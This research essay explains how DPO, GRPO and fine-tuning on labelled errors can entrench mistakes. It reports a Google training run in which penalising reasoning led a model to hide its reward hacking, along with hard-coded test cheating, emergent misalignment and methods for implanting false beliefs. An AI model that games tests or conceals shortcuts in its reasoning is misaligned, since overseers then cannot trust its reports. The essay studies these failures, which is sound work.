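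Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign when developers train a model to follow general instructions, since DPO has worked well there. The danger is greater when few answers are acceptable, or when the opposite of the preferred answer is unacceptable, as it is when the model should refuse. A developer has to read what the trained model writes to tell harmful displacement from benign, because the preferred answers lose probability in both cases.

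### Remedies that hold up the preferred answer

The most direct remedy is to add an imitation term, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. The combined loss rises if that answer loses probability, so the model can't lower it just by making the rejected answer's probability fall faster. According to Shi and colleagues, Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia did for its Nemotron model.

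In the refusal experiment, the imitation term prevented the drop in refusals and made the preferred refusals more likely. It raised their probability more than filtering out similar pairs did, but filtering produced a larger increase in the refusal rate, which the training was meant to raise.

An imitation term needs a weight, and a value that suits one model may not suit another. Razin and colleagues tried three values for each model and chose 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Like any supervised fine-tuning, the term also makes a preferred answer more likely even when it is wrong.

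DPO-Positive, the remedy from Pal's group, is more selective because it adds a penalty to DPO only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the method also blocks benign displacement, since it protects one particular wording. The refusal experiment tested a constant imitation term rather than this conditional penalty, so it doesn't show which works better for safety.

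Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to pairs with clearly different ratings, then fine-tunes the model on only the preferred answers from pairs with similar ratings. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs had similar ratings. MixDPO scored higher than DPO on three benchmarks that use language models as judges. It needs a rating for every answer and a threshold for similarity, and the model learns nothing from the rejected answers in the similar pairs.

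### Remedies that weaken the push on the rejected answer

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's part of the loss by a number slightly below one. Lowering the rejected answer's probability then reduces the loss less than raising the preferred answer's does, so a preferred answer that resembles the rejected one loses less probability along with it. Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B.

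Smaller multipliers made the preferred answers more likely, but the model ranked fewer pairs of answers correctly. Yang and colleagues recommend values close to one, because even 0.99 visibly raised the preferred answers' probability and left the ranking almost unchanged. Raising the multiplier to 1.05 soon made Llama produce unreadable text.

The gains in answer quality were less consistent. Yang and colleagues tried 16 versions of the method, some with a fixed multiplier and some with one that changed during training. They tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which a language model scores the answers out of ten. Seven versions scored higher than DPO when the model was Llama, but only three did when it was Qwen. The best version for Llama scored 6.74, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and the best for Qwen scored 7.04, compared with 6.88. With so many versions, the best would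 probably have scored slightly higher than DPO by luck.

Yang and colleagues also report a large improvement in perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. On the preferred answers in UltraFeedback's test set, perplexity was 4.5 after DPO-Shift and 19.0 after DPO. Low perplexity on those answers means that the model gives them a high probability, so the result confirms that DPO-Shift reduces displacement, not that the model writes better answers.

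Newer methods reduce the push only where it is likely to do harm. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes a gate that weakens the push on a rejected answer according to the answer's current probability, which DPO-Shift's multiplier does not take into account. The gate also keeps the loss from levelling off too early, so the preferred answer keeps receiving a useful signal. This directly targets squeezing, but it may help less when two similar answers are both still likely.

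### Changing the data or the training step

Razin and colleagues propose removing the pairs with high CHES scores before training. Calculating the scores takes little compute, since the model only has to process each answer once. The main drawback is the amount of data discarded. In the refusal experiment, they got good results when they kept between 5% and 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They have not established whether filtering also helps with general instructions, where the discarded pairs may contain more useful information.

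Pairs of two refusals tended to score higher than pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal, so the data left after filtering were more clearly about whether to refuse. This may explain why filtering improved the model's behaviour so much even though the preferred answers still lost probability.

Luo and colleagues changed how training updates the model's weights, while keeping the data and the loss the same. They used sharpness-aware training, which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. According to their analysis, this limits the rise in probability of the answer that a penalty would otherwise favour. In tests with two small models, it raised the probability of preferred answers, slowed the decline for rejected ones, and stopped the model's most likely answers from becoming more likely.

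The full method nearly doubles the training time because the model processes everything twice. Luo and colleagues avoid this by shifting only the weights of the last layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. They tested their version on the refusal task with Gemma-2B-IT, both alone and with CHES filtering. For the filtering, they removed half of the pairs rather than 95%.

| Gemma-2B-IT | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, test prompts |
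|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO, filtered pairs and sharpness-aware | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Filtering helped more than sharpness-aware training, and combining them helped much more than either alone. That makes sense if they address different problems, with filtering removing similar pairs and the sharpness-aware step reducing the squeeze from those that remain. The test percentages are all consistent with a set of 65 prompts. If that was the size, plain DPO's drop was one prompt and the combined method's gain was ten, so the larger differences are more convincing than the smaller ones.

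Sharpness-aware training also helped in more general tasks. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 19.0% to 23.1%, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.1% to only 13.9%. The benefit depends on how far the developer chooses to shift the weights. In a dialogue test with Pythia-2.8B, the model trained with DPO alone beat the model from before preference training 70.5% of the time. The best shift raised this to 72.3%, and a shift a hundred times larger lowered it to 65.5%.

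### Larger and more recent models

Most of the experiments that directly measured the probability of preferred answers used models with one to eight billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards. Shi and colleagues also tested a 35-billion-parameter model, which showed the same curved relationship between probability and performance as their smaller one. Together, these experiments are weak evidence about how often catastrophic displacement happens in the strongest current models.

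*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* reports a much larger test, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. Its method, CW-DPO, has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on good answers while keeping the probability of bad answers from falling too early. The second applies DPO with a weight that reduces the downward push on rejected answers as they become unlikely. The rejected answers come mainly from the model itself.

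Over five runs, plain DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on several benchmarks. It scored 71.1 against 71.8 on MMMU, which contains questions about images from many academic subjects, and 84.9 against 86.2 on MMBench, another test of image understanding. On MMBench it was no better than the original model. On Flickr30k, a test of image captioning, it beat supervised fine-tuning on both reported measures. CW-DPO scored highest on every benchmark, with 74.6 on MMMU and 89.6 on MMBench.

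These results show that plain DPO can still give disappointing results in a large model, and that penalizing rejected answers less strongly can help. But we can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether preferred answers lost probability, and CW-DPO's extra fine-tuning stage may explain part of its advantage.

In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described likelihood displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its relatives. It suggests that pairs of similar answers may contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for a loss based on the gap in likelihood between them. Its method looks for small changes to the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, rather than changes that only widen the gap.

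## Reinforcement learning on a model's own failed attempts

Reinforcement learning penalises failures the model has just produced, whereas preference training often penalises stored answers. This difference changes which errors training suppresses and how strongly.

### How a group of attempts becomes an update

One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model. Each round of training has four steps:

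1. The model makes several attempts, often eight, at the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, which gives the attempt's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one. The size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

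The formula for the advantage of attempt i is:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here r_i is the attempt's score, μ is the group's average score, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 eight times and gives the correct answer, 408, twice and 398 six times. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The table gives the advantages for other groups of eight.

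| Right attempts | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so each attempt with the rarer outcome carries more weight. A model that usually fails gets a light penalty for each failure and a large reward for each success.

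GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Once a token in a wrong attempt has lost a set fraction of its original probability, such as a fifth, the algorithm stops pushing it down until the next batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, has the same limit but trains a second model to estimate the expected score instead of comparing attempts within a group.

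### Groups in which every attempt fails

When all eight attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the group has no effect on the model. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt will fail all eight about 17% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will fail all eight 92% of the time. If the model answers 398 every time, GRPO leaves that error as likely as before. By the definitions used here that is entrenchment, though only because the attempts produce no update.

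Yang (2026) ran into this problem in *ANCORA* when training a three-billion-parameter model to write programs that the software Verus could prove correct. At first only 0.4% of the model's outputs passed, and reinforcement learning from that starting point failed. Over several rounds, Yang collected the passing outputs and fine-tuned the model on them, which raised the pass rate to 26.6%. Reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO then raised it to 81.5%, in a run that drew its starting problems from the same benchmark.

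A developer might instead give partial credit, so that even a failed group has some scores above the average. But GRPO would then reward the best of the failures. If all eight attempts answer 398 and two of them earn partial credit for a tidy layout, training makes the answer 398 in a tidy layout more likely. Yang tried partial credit for features such as a complete code block and found that it repeatedly made the final model worse. These were exploratory runs rather than a controlled comparison, but the result is what one would expect from the formula.

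### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that models improved when trained only with penalties on their wrong answers, which suggests that such penalties are not mainly harmful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. They used only the wrong attempts in one version of the training and only the right ones in another, and compared both with PPO and GRPO, which use all the attempts.

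They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure depends on whether the model can still find a right answer occasionally. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

Training only on failures improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of test problems. Although the model never trained on a right answer, its Pass@1 was comparable to that of models trained with PPO and GRPO, and it generally outperformed them at 256 attempts. Training only on successes also improved Pass@1, but beyond about eight attempts the resulting model did worse than the original model. It had become more accurate on average but had lost the ability to solve some problems.

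The results for Qwen3-4B differed more sharply. This model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers, and the researchers trained it with that mode turned off. Training only on failures raised its Pass@1 on the MATH test set to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it reaches in thinking mode. GRPO raised it to 93.9%, and training only on successes did not improve it.

The previous sections give reason to expect the opposite, since a penalty on an unlikely answer can strengthen the model's most likely mistake. But here training penalises the errors the model itself makes, so it penalises the most likely ones most often. In the earlier example with four possible answers to 17 × 24, penalising whatever wrong answer the model gives means penalising 398 twelve times as often as 428, on average. The table shows one average step of size 1, using the same rules as before.

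| Answer | Before | Average change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0.60 | −0.150 | 0.54 |
| 408 (correct) | 0.25 | +0.188 | 0.31 |
| 418 | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.10 |
| 428 | 0.05 | −0.013 | 0.05 |

The correct answer gains at the expense of the usual error, and the rare errors hardly change. Penalising 428 alone had raised 398 to 0.71. The average push on a wrong answer also shrinks as that answer disappears, because training can only penalise answers the model produces.

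With unlimited attempts at each question, penalising failures and rewarding successes would initially change the model in the same way, because lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of right ones by the same amount. With only eight attempts, the two kinds of training affect different answers. Zhu and colleagues explain that rewarding successes raises the probability of the few right solutions the model happened to produce and lowers that of everything else, including other right solutions. The rewarded solutions are then more likely to appear in the next group of attempts, where training raises their probability again. Penalising a failure makes it less likely to recur and spreads the lost probability over other answers the model was already reasonably likely to give.

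Their measurements of entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options, fit this account. Entropy fell quickly when they trained on successes, stayed close to its original level when they trained on failures, and ended up in between with PPO and GRPO. They also trained on both kinds of attempt with more weight on the failures, which improved overall Pass@k on all three test sets.

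All this depends on the right answer already being among the plausible alternatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a specialised mathematics model, and Qwen3-4B could already solve nearly all of the MATH problems in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalties refine what a model knows and don't introduce new behaviour. If a model has hardly any chance of answering 408, the same penalties would turn 398 into another wrong answer.

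### Wrong attempts that contain right steps

A wrong attempt is rarely wrong throughout, but GRPO gives all its tokens the same advantage. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied how this affects the correct attempts in the same group. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept only the problems where some of the eight attempts were correct and some were wrong. For each problem, they applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how much more likely the correct attempts had become.

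Many correct attempts became only slightly more likely, and in one model a substantial share became less likely. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. The term is broader than likelihood displacement in preference training because it also covers correct answers that become only slightly more likely. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains were much larger, several times larger for many problems.

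In the multiplication example, suppose all eight attempts begin with "17 × 20 = 340". Two continue correctly to 408, and six get 17 × 4 wrong and end at 398. Each right attempt pushes the shared first step up by 1.73 and each wrong one pushes it down by 0.58, so the pushes cancel exactly. The same happens at any step the whole group shares, so training can reinforce a right attempt only at the points where it differs from the wrong ones.

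A correct step can lose probability if it appears in a larger share of the wrong attempts than of the right ones. If one of the two right attempts and four of the six wrong ones write "17 × 20 = 340", while the others split the problem differently, the net push on that step is −0.58.

Steps that are similar but not identical can also interfere with each other. For example, the penalty on adding 340 and 58 in a wrong attempt can carry over to adding 340 and 68 in a right one, because the model represents the two steps similarly. Deng and colleagues prove, under the same simplifying assumption that Razin and colleagues made for preference pairs, that a wrong attempt holds a right one back more when their hidden embeddings are more alike. Among the wrong attempts behind the smallest gains, they found some that were nearly right and others that had reached the right answer but gave it in the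 wrong format.

These small gains may be less harmful than they seem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 1.3% lower on average when trained without penalties than with ordinary GRPO, even though its right attempts gained more probability. Much of that extra probability would have gone to steps like "17 × 20 = 340", which can lead to 398 as easily as to 408. The likelihood of the sampled right attempts is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as it was with the refusals, which a model could word in many ways.

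Deng and colleagues' remedy is to penalize wrong attempts more selectively. Their method compares each token in a wrong attempt with the correct attempts in the same group, and weakens the penalty on the tokens where it would most lower the probability of the correct attempts. These tokens often matched key reasoning steps in the correct solutions. Models with up to three billion parameters scored consistently higher on mathematics tests when trained with this method than with GRPO. The method can't help when a group has no correct attempt.

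### When the decline feeds on itself

In single-answer mathematics problems, lazy likelihood displacement mostly slows learning. It appears to be far more destructive in search agents, models that write a query, read the documents a search engine returns, and either search again or answer. Developers often find that GRPO training of these agents goes well for a while and then collapses. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the likelihood of correct attempts through such a run in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, training small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions.

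At first, the likelihood of correct attempts stayed flat while the agent's scores improved. Between about steps 60 and 120, the likelihood fell slowly while scores kept rising. After step 120, it dropped sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. A developer who watched only the scores would have thought the run was succeeding for most of that time.

The researchers then repeated the single-update test from the earlier mathematics study at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, a single GRPO update made correct attempts less likely for more than half of the questions. The model's entropy also rose steeply, and it began to write meaningless strings of tokens. Answer length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so longer attempts or more searching can't explain the decline.

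Deng and colleagues give two reasons why search makes the problem worse. The first is that failed attempts often start well. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a right attempt did. The agent had learned to search properly but still gave wrong answers, and training penalized the good searches along with those answers. The likelihood of the first search also fell faster than that of the next step. If the good queries had been identical, their likelihood needn't have fallen, because right attempts would have raised it at least as much as wrong attempts lowered it, provided the queries were more common in right attempts. But different queries can find the same documents, so the drop probably came from penalties on similar queries.

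The other reason is that the model did not write the search results, and reading unfamiliar text makes it less sure of its next words. Training excludes the documents from the loss, but they still affect everything that follows. A penalty pushes harder on an improbable token than on a probable one, so each round of training leaves the model less confident and makes the next round's penalties more disruptive. Deng and colleagues call this cycle a "death spiral".

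Deng and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a term to the loss. The term applies only when an action in a response, such as a search or an answer, has become less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Averaged over seven question-answering tests, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% higher in relative terms than with plain GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model 37.1% higher. Part of this gain is probably due to plain GRPO scoring badly because its training was unstable. The result supports the claim that falling likelihood causes the collapse, but not conclusively, because a term that resists change could steady training for other reasons. Other researchers had blamed the collapse on small mismatches between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them. Deng and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why PPO stays comparatively stable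 on the same task.

This kind of instability also occurs in larger models. According to Yang, Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checkable proofs, was also trained with GRPO and had an early "format collapse". Its developers dealt with it by randomly discarding some of the attempts with negative advantages. Yang suspects the danger is greatest in tasks like this, where only a tiny fraction of possible outputs is valid and pushing the model away from one failure is likely to produce another.

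### Fresh failures and stored ones

Zhu and colleagues showed what penalties do on their own, but in GRPO and DPO penalties act alongside rewards. Wang and colleagues devised a way to track the two separately throughout a training run. After the run finished, they collected the final model's answers to a set of held-out prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they calculated whether the rewards and the penalties would each have moved the model towards or away from those answers.

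Training with penalties alone moved the model towards its final answers throughout. In this respect the result agrees with Zhu and colleagues, since the penalties steered the model as if towards a target, though nobody had specified one.

In DPO, which used stored pairs, the rewards had most of the effect on prompts like those in the training data, and the effect of the penalties had no clear direction. On prompts from a different data set, the rewards had the larger effect at first and the penalties opposed it, but later in training this reversed. To test whether the opposing part was only a hindrance, Wang and colleagues removed the penalties early in the run or the rewards late in it. Both changes made the final model worse.

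This swap did not happen in PPO and GRPO, which used fresh attempts. The rewards kept moving the model towards its final answers, and the penalties kept moving it away from them. In PPO the two effects nearly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues think the penalties keep the model exploring by stopping it from settling too soon on the answers it currently prefers. That would also fit the higher entropy that Zhu and colleagues found.

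The method itself may produce some of this contrast. In on-policy training, the penalised attempts come from the model, so many will resemble its final answers, and making them less likely will look like a push away from those answers. The measure also uses the final answers as its reference point whether or not they are correct. It can show that stored and fresh failures affect a model's final answers differently, but not which kind of failure corrects more errors.

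Wang and colleagues got better results by varying the strength of the penalties during training. For DPO, they gradually shifted the weight from rewards to penalties. For GRPO, one version strengthened the penalties as the model began to solve more problems on every attempt, when it is most at risk of settling on a single solution. The adjusted methods beat the standard ones on every model and task they tried, over three runs each. But the researchers chose the settings separately using validation data, and the best choice could be weaker penalties in some versions and stronger ones in others, so developers have no single setting to copy.

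### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

The checker described so far evaluates only the final answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that only recognises the test cases. If the checker also evaluates the reasoning, a penalty meant to discourage the shortcut can instead discourage the model from mentioning it.

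This happened by accident in a training run at Google. Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

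During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking rather than confirmed cases, but it suggests that a count of suspicious words would have greatly exaggerated the improvement.

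This outcome is unsurprising given how group comparison works. Suppose a model takes the same shortcut in three attempts at a task and admits it in one. If the penalty falls only on the admission, the other two attempts score above the group average and training makes them more likely. Because the shortcut itself is not penalized, training entrenches the error and removes only the admission.

A single accidental run can show that this is possible. Google could also compare it with a similar run in which the checker could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about hacking in the accidental run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since models can learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning even when nobody penalises their reasoning.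 One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model or with a different penalty. To find out, developers would have to deliberately recreate the accidental setup, with several runs of each kind.

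## Fine-tuning on errors that are labelled as errors

Reinforcement learning and preference training make an error less likely. A simpler approach is to leave the error in the training text and label it as wrong. Much ordinary text already has this form, such as textbooks that list common mistakes and programming guides that show insecure code under the heading "do not use". Developers may also want a model to recognise bad behaviour, which means training it on examples that it shouldn't copy. Training on labelled errors is safe only if the model learns the label along with the error and continues to associate the two.

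### False documents with warnings

Researchers can test this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They invent a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this technique to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents for each. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to ones the researchers call egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

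In one version of the experiment, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice also identified the false parts. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. Even a notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" made no difference to the plausible claims. Yet the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy when asked.

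Mayne and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in detail and named it in their paper's title, *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and used about 10,000 synthetic documents for each. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, describes some of these documents, such as Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Each document had a strongly worded warning before and after it, one of which called the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

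To measure belief, Mayne and colleagues asked the models questions about the claims and calculated how often the answers treated the claims as true. The table shows the averages for Qwen3.5-397B.

| What the model received | Belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents that also gave the true version | 39.9% |
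| The documents with warnings in its prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the documents without being fine-tuned on them (last row). The failure therefore comes mainly from fine-tuning rather than from misreading the text.

Supplying the truth helped much more than the warning alone. For the Sheeran claim, this could mean naming the real winner, Noah Lyles. People also need the right answer more than they need to be told that a claim is false, and refutation texts give them both. But 39.9% is still about sixteen times the starting rate, so the truth only partly displaced the false claim.

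### Negation inside the sentence

When Mayne and colleagues moved the negation into the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", belief ended much lower, at 0% in one test and 7% in another.

The way a model learns from text suggests why. If the training text is "The next line is false. 17 × 24 = 398.", the update raises the probability of 398 directly after "17 × 24 =", which is what usually comes before the answer. The warning is also in the context, but the model can predict 398 just as well without using the warning. If the text is instead "17 × 24 is not 398", the update raises the probability of "not" after "17 × 24 is", and of 398 only after "is not". A model that ignores the negation will predict this sentence badly.

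The separate warning is even weaker in a long document, which may contain dozens of sentences about Sheeran's medal, training and rivals, each worded like ordinary news. The warning may be hundreds of tokens away from the sentence the model is learning to predict.

Skill at handling the word "not" probably doesn't explain why local negation succeeds. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) had already reported that early language models could hardly tell positive sentences from negative ones.

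*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a possible explanation. In two models that had not yet been post-trained, an internal signal for truth depended on whether a city and a country belonged together and was unaffected by negation. Post-training corrected the models' answers. But a model trained on "Sheeran did not win" can repeat that sentence without working out what the negation implies.

Developers can't use local negation for everything. They would have to rewrite every false sentence, and insecure code has no negated form. The method also doesn't supply a right answer. "Sheeran did not win" fully corrects the Sheeran claim, but a model that has learned only that 17 × 24 is not 398 might still answer 418.

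### What the loss covers

Loss masking is another way to treat the label and the error differently. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues began every false document with a short marker and left the marker out of the loss. They did this to stop models from mentioning the false claim in unrelated conversations, and it mostly worked, but the models still believed the claim when asked about it. Masking the text before a false statement does little to stop a model from learning the statement, because the model is still trained to predict it.

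Masking the false text itself should help more. Slocum and colleagues also trained models on synthetic chats that presupposed the false claims. Masking the user's side, so that the models trained only on the assistant's replies, implanted weaker beliefs than training on both sides of the conversation. Masking also leaves fewer tokens to learn from, which may account for some of the difference.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which the false fact is inside a masked tag in the prompt and the model trains on documents that follow from it. When the tag contained the fact, the trained models maintained it in 47–55% of conversations in which someone challenged them, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But the belief depended on the prompt and was weaker than the belief produced by ordinary document training. Masking limited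 where the model used the falsehood, but the falsehood still affected what the model learned.

### Disbelief that does not last

In principle, a model can learn to predict documents that carry warnings without treating their claims as true, because it only has to learn that such stories follow such warnings. Mayne and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can produce and maintain this behaviour. They first trained a model until it could fit the documents while still treating the claims as false. They then continued with ordinary fine-tuning, and the model gradually began to treat the claims as true.

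Every training example about Sheeran's medal comes with a warning, so training never tests what the model would answer without one. A model that believes the story in every context can therefore have the same loss as one that still disbelieves it and produces it only after a warning. Which one results depends on which change to the parameters is easier to make, and a general belief seems to be easier than a conditional one. Penman suggests that the warning's short length relative to the document may contribute, since the false story supplies most of the tokens.

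This kind of entrenchment is easy to miss because the model could still reject the claim when tested early in training. Similarly, people's confident errors can return a week after they learn the correction, but here more training on the same material brings the error back.

Mayne and colleagues compare their result with human memory for negated claims. People who hear that a claim is false can later remember the claim but not that it was false. People with amnesia made a similar mistake when they accepted their own wrong guesses as words they had been taught. But forgetting is a poor description of the model's error. The model is trained on the warning thousands of times and could probably repeat it, yet it answers questions about the claim as if the warning did not apply.

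### Bad behaviour marked as forbidden

The same failure can occur with behaviour. Mayne and colleagues also trained models on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden. Penman reports that a model trained this way misbehaved almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels. This happened in only some of the models tested, so the result is less general than the one for false claims.

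A small earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. The flawed code was presented as a normal solution in one condition and labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE" in another. Enkhbayar then asked the models to write programs that could plausibly contain such flaws.

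| Training material | Outputs with the flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code without warnings | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra secure code only | 10.0% |

Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning format. The model had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then the flawed code. This is slightly better than writing the flawed code without comment, because a reader would see the warning. But the model was asked for a working program, and the label didn't lead it to write a secure one.

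The evidence is limited, because Enkhbayar worked alone and tested only one small model on one kind of task. The percentages are all consistent with 30 outputs per condition, which would mean the warned and unwarned conditions differed by only two outputs. A sample that small couldn't reliably detect a moderate benefit from warnings. But any benefit was far too small to make the warned code safe to train on, since the rate of flawed outputs was still more than four times the baseline.

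### Asking for the bad behaviour

Two papers from October 2025 describe an instruction that does reduce what a model learns from bad examples, a method both call inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model on the bad responses, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated the method with harmless habits in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would learn both habits and use them on other subjects too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered almost entirely in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped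 the capitals.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Beginning the training examples with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by three data sets. But it did not correct the narrow behaviour in the data, which the models still consistently showed when tested without the instruction. The model trained on insecure code, for example, kept writing it. They think this may be because the instruction described general malice and not the coding habit.

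In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used instructions that asked for the narrow behaviour itself. In one of four experiments, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding an instruction to the training prompts to write code that works only on that test made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than the original model, even though every solution in its training data was a cheat. It had probably learned the format and syntax of good answers from these solutions.

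The other experiments dealt with a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, excessive agreement with users about mathematics, and rude replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all of them, but its effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the excessive agreement, but the instruction was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Early experiments also suggested that the protection may weaken as training continues. That would be another similarity to the disbelief that Mayne and colleagues could not make last.

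### Why a request can work where a warning fails

Instructing a model to behave in a certain way makes that behaviour more likely even before training. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of replying in Spanish to an ordinary question and a 90% chance after the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Training pushes up a target's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the first push towards Spanish is 0.999 without the instruction and only 0.1 with it. With the instruction, the model already does most of what the training example demonstrates, so it has little left to learn.

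*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea as a difference between two log probabilities:

A = log p(response | prompt with the request) − log p(response | ordinary prompt)

In the Spanish example, A is the logarithm of 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 6.8. The larger A is, the more the request already accounts for the response, and the less the update has to change the model's general habits. A warning that a story is false accounts for little of the story. It doesn't specify that Ed Sheeran wins a race, so the model still has to learn that from training.

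Some of the evidence supports this account. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. Instructions on unrelated subjects, such as which programming language to avoid, did much less to prevent cheating.

But smaller updates can't be the whole explanation. None of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, yet some of them inoculated it well. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever it contains. A model can learn to associate a behaviour with a prompt that always accompanies it, and then show the behaviour less when the prompt is absent.

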